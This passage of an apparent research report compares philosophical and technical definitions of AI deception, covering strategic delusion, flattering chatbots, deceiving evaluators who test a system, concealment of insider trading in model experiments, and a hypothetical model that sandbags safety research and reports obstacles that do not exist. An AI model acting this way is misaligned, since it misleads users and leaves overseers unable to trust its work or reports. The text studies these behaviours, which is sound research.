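A simpler rule would require AI systems to say only what they believe. Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce it across all systems, because a developer could evade it by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. Regulators could certify only the designs they know how to check, but this might be expensive and drive developers away.

A network of AI systems might also produce a falsehood even if no part contradicts its own beliefs. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. They still consider honesty certification useful as part of a broader standard, but object to relying on honesty alone.

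Park and colleagues accept that truthfulness is easier to measure, but they worry that a model may become more truthful by representing the world more accurately, and that this could also help it deceive people when deception serves its goals. They therefore want researchers to work separately on making models' outputs match their internal representations.

The remaining argument of Evans and colleagues, which is based on incentives rather than an experiment, concerns systems whose internal representations are wrong. Suppose training rewards a system both for making a false statement and for being honest. The system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Training could produce the delusion without anyone planning it. A developer could also induce it deliberately, then deploy the system where the false belief misleads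 users but causes the system few problems. If beliefs were easy to modify, a system might change its own for the length of a conversation.

### Strategic delusion and Ward's third condition

Ward's third condition for deception is that the signaller does not believe the proposition, so a tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call does not deceive. Strategic delusion could let a system that benefits from its mistake escape the definition in the same way, depending on how the system is deluded.

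Consider two AI systems selling a battery with a dangerous fault. This example comes from neither Ward nor Evans. Both systems receive complaints that point to the fault, dismiss them, and tell buyers that the battery is safe. The developers trained one system only to sell. They trained the other to sell but never to contradict a fact that it observes directly. Ward's belief test asks what each would say if it could observe the fault:

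| Training | What it tells buyers now | What it would say if it observed the fault | Does it believe the battery is safe? | Verdict under Ward's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To sell | Safe | Safe | No | Deception |
| To sell without contradicting observed facts | Safe | Unsafe | Yes | No deception |

The first system would call the battery safe whatever it observed, so it fails the belief test. Ward's definition therefore already covers the crudest form of delusion, in which a system repeats a falsehood regardless of the facts. But the second system passes the test, so the definition does not cover it, even though it tells buyers the same falsehood. Training it to be honest changed how the definition classifies it but did not protect buyers.

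Ward's test misses the second system because it shows the system the fault directly, while the system's delusion lies in how it interprets complaints. The footnote in *Truthful AI* suggests instead changing whether the battery is faulty and letting the system find out in the usual way. If both systems call the battery safe whether or not it is, because that wins the sale, both are lying under Evans and colleagues' definition.

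We could also look at the system's other decisions. Suppose the second system also runs the warehouse, where it keeps these batteries away from anything flammable and sets money aside for refunds. It is acting as though the batteries are dangerous, which is evidence that it does not believe its sales talk. We judge people's sincerity in much the same way. Evans and colleagues likewise expect the beliefs we ascribe to a system to predict its behaviour wherever it acts competently.

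A test across many decisions could therefore expose a belief that the system acts on only when selling. It could also cover a system that changes its own beliefs before a conversation. The system decides to make that change while it does not yet believe the falsehood, and it may do so to win the sale.

Ward would have to extend his definitions to use such a test. Each agent in the 2023 abstract's examples makes one decision. Ward and colleagues also limit their 2024 account of intention to a single decision and leave multiple decisions to future work. That single decision can represent the choice of a whole policy. An extended belief test would need a rule for systems whose decisions conflict, since a system might treat the battery as dangerous in the warehouse and as safe everywhere else.

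Even then, the test would not catch a system that acts on its false belief in everything it does. If it also stores the batteries carelessly and saves nothing for refunds, it behaves like a seller who sincerely thinks the batteries are safe. Ward's definition would treat this as an honest mistake. If a developer induced the belief to increase sales, the developer may be deceiving the buyers, but if the belief arose unplanned in training, there may be no deceiver.

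Delusion of this kind makes a system worse at running a warehouse, so training that also rewards good warehouse management should discourage it. A chatbot that only talks to customers does not face this disadvantage, and it makes no warehouse decisions that anyone could compare with its statements. Evaluators using the negligence standard would not need such decisions, because they would ask whether an AI system of the time, given the same complaints, could have recognised that the battery was probably unsafe.

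## Where the accounts disagree

Ward's definition and the three intention-free standards agree on many ordinary lies but disagree on the five cases below. The original sources discuss only a few of these cases, so most of the verdicts are this report's inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Ward | Kenton and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak army defends its position to look strong | Deception | Deception, if defending usually means strength | Deception, if it does this regularly | No breach |
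| A chatbot trusts a faulty stock list, says an item is in stock and earns a reward for the customer's visit | No deception | Deception | No deception, if the fault is an accident | No breach, if it had good reason to trust the list |
| A chatbot trained to win approval tells users that their weak business plans are sound | Deception, if it would stop once approval was certain | Deception | Deception | Breach, if it could have recognised the weakness |
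| A chatbot invents a court case and gains nothing by it | No deception | Error | No deception, if the invention is an accident | Breach, if it should have known the case was probably not real |
| Mary truthfully says that Valentino has been ill, to hide that she saw him last night | Deception | Deception, if what she implies is part of her meaning | Deception, if she does this regularly | No breach |

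Ward's own example of bluffing is a war game. Under Kenton and colleagues' account, whether the bluff is deceptive depends on what defending usually means, since weak signallers in the game defend too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists bluffs and feints among the behaviours that Park and colleagues discuss. Evans and colleagues' standard covers only statements, so an AI system could bluff through its bets in poker without breaching it.

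Under Ward's test, the chatbot in the stock-list case believes its answer, as the mistaken umpire does. Kenton and colleagues do not include belief in their conditions, so whether they would count the answer as deception depends on the reward. Park and colleagues exclude false outputs that a system produces by accident.

Applying Ward's definition to the flattering chatbot requires an experiment. We tell the chatbot that the user has already given it the top rating. If it then points out the plan's weaknesses, it was praising the plan to win the rating, which meets Ward's first condition. If it keeps praising the plan, the flattery is probably a habit left over from training, which Ward's definition does not count as deception. The accounts of Kenton et al. and Park et al. don't need this experiment, because we already know that training rewarded approval. The standard in Evans et al. covers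 the claim that the plan is sound, but probably not a vaguer compliment such as "what an original idea".

The invented court case breaches only the truthfulness standard. It harms a lawyer who cites it whether or not the chatbot gained anything. Mary's answer meets the truthfulness standard, because every word of it is true, but it is deceptive under the other accounts. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers it if her words are taken to mean what they imply, or if her silence about last night counts as a withheld signal.

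### Telling deception from error

Philosophers generally expect a definition of deception to exclude honest mistakes. In a draft paper, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Tom-Felix Thormann argues that behavioural definitions do not do this consistently. Thormann calls a definition behavioural if it does not refer to anything like a belief or desire in the deceiving system. The draft criticises two recent proposals.

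The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. Leonard Dung, in a 2025 paper that Thormann quotes, says a system has the capacity for deception if it can cause false beliefs or prevent true ones, and does so because this helps its goals. For Dung, a system has a goal if describing it that way helps us explain and predict what it does.

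Thormann tests both proposals on an example about another woman called Mary. It is Monday, but her phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday. She tells John they must hurry to their Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday.

Most people would say that Mary made a mistake, but she meets Tarsney's condition for deception because she moved John away from what he would believe if he knew the date. She also caused a false belief because doing so helped her avoid mockery, which meets Dung's condition.

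Thormann gives a parallel example for language models. People on several internet forums wrongly claim there is a seahorse emoji, and a model trained on those forums represents this as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks for a source, the model convinces her by linking to a forum. If the model has the goal of pleasing users, this example also meets both conditions.

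Thormann concedes that neither Tarsney nor Dung proposed a full definition of deception. Tarsney defined deceptive statements, while Dung defined a minimal capacity for deception and added further dimensions, such as how skilful a system is and how much it knows about its situation. Dung also agrees that a system's beliefs, if it has any, matter more to whether it deceives than the benefit of the false belief to its goals. Thormann therefore concludes only that neither proposal extends easily to strategic deception, the more sophisticated kind that the draft sets out to define.

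Thormann does not discuss Kenton and colleagues, but the example seems to count against them too. John responds to the phone by no longer mocking Mary, which benefits her. His response would be appropriate if it were Tuesday, but it is not. Kenton and colleagues could object that Mary has no training objective, since they wrote their definition for an AI signaller and a human receiver. But we can replace her with a scheduling assistant that has a faulty clock and earns a reward whenever users accept its reminders.

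They could also reply that one faulty clock is not the systematic behaviour they had in mind. This does not help with the seahorse emoji, since the model would give everyone who asked the same wrong answer with the same link. They wanted to separate deception from error so that developers would know what to fix, but developers who applied the definition here would look at the reward when the fault lies in the clock or the forum posts.

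A large survey from November 2025 tries to solve this problem while still leaving intention out. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, adapt the same biological tradition. On their definition, a signal is deceptive when:

1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
2. the action is rational given what the receiver now believes;
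3. the receiver's belief does not match the signaller's belief.

Mary and John both believe that it is Tuesday, so Mary does not meet the third condition for deception. But Chen and colleagues say the definition sets mental states aside, and this condition requires us to know what the signaller believes. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true, so someone like Sartre's prisoner, who tries to mislead but accidentally tells the truth, could count as deceiving if he gained by it.

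For hallucinations, Chen and colleagues offer three tests that do not require the system to have a belief. A falsehood is strategic if it becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, recurs in similar contexts, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. An invented reference that happens to please one user fails the second test. The seahorse answer passes the second and third, so it is strategic only if the model would also produce claims that other nonexistent emojis exist whenever users would like to hear them. If the model only repeats what people claim on forums, its answer is an error.

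### Whether intention matters for risk

Tarsney leaves mental states out for a practical reason. An AI system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician, or persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney also points out that a political campaign might use a language model to write millions of individual messages, some of which could be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing or intending it.

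Tarsney's definition compares listeners' beliefs with what they would conclude if they had seen everything, while the definitions of Ward, Park and Kenton compare beliefs with the truth. Measuring beliefs against the truth would require a third party to decide what is true. It could also permit paternalism, such as hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

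Tarsney's definition gives an odd result when the public record is wrong. An AI system that truthfully reports an unpublished finding may move people away from what the record would lead them to believe, and its report would then count as deceptive. Applying the definition would also require evaluators to record what people believe before and after hearing from a system, and what they conclude after studying the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and therefore proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context.

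Tarsney considers Evans and colleagues' ban on negligent falsehoods desirable but too weak. A politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes", knowing that everyone will, misleads listeners without saying anything false. Evans and colleagues would have listeners ask follow-up questions, but people who receive an advertisement or a campaign message often cannot. A capable system might also gain so much trust that users never think to ask, or it might find a misleading answer that avoids negligent falsehood. Tarsney acknowledges that Evans and colleagues never claimed their method would be enough.

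Thormann agrees that a persuasive system is dangerous regardless of its internal workings, but argues that those workings help predict how persuasive it will be. A system that tracks what its listener believes, what evidence she can check and how she forms opinions could choose a different falsehood for each listener. Another system might mislead people only by reflex, as an opossum does when it feigns death. Thormann expects the first to succeed more often. If the second could also adapt to each listener, that would be strong evidence that it was tracking their beliefs too.

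Tarsney partly accepts this in a footnote, allowing that a system that intends to deceive may have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances. The remaining disagreement is about how much this matters. Thormann's argument is conceptual and concerns success with a given listener. It includes no measured comparison between a system that intends to deceive and one that doesn't. Tarsney is also worried about scale, because a crude falsehood that fools one listener in a hundred still fools ten thousand people if a million hear it.

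Flexibility matters more when the listener is an evaluator. A system that misleads by reflex will probably mislead in tests as it does in use, so testers can find the problem. Thormann's flexible system could take into account whether it was being tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* treats the deception of evaluators as a separate concern because it could make many other risks worse.

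### What behaviour can reveal

If intention does matter, someone has to detect it, and Ward concedes in a 2023 abstract that behaviour may not be enough to reveal it. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-4 stopped translating instructions for explosives. Thormann adds that a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest system.

Thormann's solution is to look for internal states that function partly like beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. A system has a generalised belief and a generalised desire if the two states together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system desires when what it believes is true, and if changing either state can change the behaviour. A thermostat has both, though only about temperature, because it turns the heating on or off depending on its reading and its setting. A table has neither, because it cannot act in response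 to anything.

The states must also exist because they were useful in training or because a designer wanted them, which is the sense of "function" that Artiga and Paternotte use for deception. On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone when:

1. its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or keeps her from learning the truth;
2. it has a generalised belief that the claim is false;
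3. it acts because it desires her to have the false belief, or to lack the true one, and believes that this behaviour will achieve that.

This definition of strategic deception avoids a gap in Ward's. A shop assistant who offers a discount to sell a coat wrongly labelled as wool does not want the customer to think it is wool, so under this definition he does not deceive her. But the definition is stricter than Ward's about the speaker's belief. A car dealer who has no idea whether the brakes work does not believe they are faulty, so he does not strategically deceive the buyer about them.

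Researchers have found possible signs of beliefs and desires in language models. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues that Thormann describes, models had different internal patterns for true and false statements, and for instructions to lie or be honest. When models lied, the patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers. Replacing those patterns with the ones from honest answers made the models answer honestly. This suggests that something like a belief and something like a desire jointly produce the lie, but it does not show that the models lied because they expected a listener to believe them. Thormann proposes looking for a representation of this effect on the listener at the end of a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model deceives less well.

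Yakov Pyotr Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, asks what else could have produced the same behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) begins with a machine that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and conceals it. Nothing in the machine chose concealment for its effect on the user, though anyone who saw only those cases might call it deceitful.

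Shkolnikov then ran experiments on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model scores each possible next word, and software then picks one, often partly at random. Because both models' weights are public, Shkolnikov could measure which answer a model scored highest before the software picked one.

The first experiment told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not yet have chosen differently from one run to another. When Shkolnikov later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options. If the prompt supplied a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Asking a model afterwards what it had in mind therefore does not show that it had anything in mind, which is a reason for caution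 in using a model's later answers to establish what it believed when it spoke.

In the second experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The software sometimes picked the false answer even when the model favoured the true one. The software's settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. Shkolnikov found that about one in five answers in those cases was false.

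The third experiment is the most relevant to intention. Each model played a trading system that had bought shares after an inside tip, and its manager, Amy, asked about the source of the trade. In one version Amy knew nothing about the tip, and in the other she already knew. When no money depended on the answer, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher if Amy didn't know about the tip than if she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

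The models' preference therefore responded to whether there was anything left to hide. Ward's 2022 definition also checked for an incentive to deceive by revealing the secret to the target. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the truthful answer was "yes", but only 8 points and 1 point when it was "no". Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would preserve the profits, but checks showed that the models had not reliably understood those rules, so the experiment could not settle whether they concealed the tip for gain.

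A final experiment compared giving the models a motive for concealment with telling them to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows a deceptive goal originating in the model, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it.

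Ward's definition does not require the goal to come from the model. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and still counted the result as GPT-4's intention. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows someone else to supply the objective. Where a goal comes from matters for whether a model has purposes of its own, but a model can deceive someone even when it was given the goal.

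### An unexplained drop in performance

Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research, and the model completes fewer of the safety tasks. It sometimes abandons working solutions or reports obstacles that do not exist. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some outputs over others. The model's written reasoning contains ethical doubts about the safety work, but the developer cannot find the cause of the gap.

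Chen and colleagues list sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, as a form of deception. But the developer in this example does not know whether the model underperformed deliberately. The other accounts would each need different evidence:

- **Ward** would need to know whether the model worked badly in order to influence the researchers' decisions, for example to make them drop a project. One could tell it that they would drop the project anyway and see whether its work improved. One could also show it that an obstacle was not real and see whether it still reported one.
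- **Kenton and colleagues** would need to know how people responded to the poor work during training, and whether that response raised the model's reward. The growth of the gap during reinforcement learning makes a link with reward plausible but does not identify the response.
- **Park and colleagues** would need to know whether the model regularly left people with a false belief about its effort or the difficulty of the task, and what outcome this served.
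- **Evans and colleagues** would need the model's statements. An invented obstacle is a negligent falsehood if the model should have recognised that it was probably not real. Poor work that the model hands over without comment is not a statement at all.
- **Tarsney** would need to know what the researchers would have concluded about the work with all the available information and enough time.
- **Thormann** would need evidence from inside the model that it represented what the researchers would believe, and that this representation helped to cause the poor work.

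The ethical doubts suggest one explanation on which these accounts would disagree. A reluctant model might put less effort into a task without trying to make anyone believe anything. The researchers could still be wrong about how hard the model had tried, but it would not have deceived them under Ward's definition.
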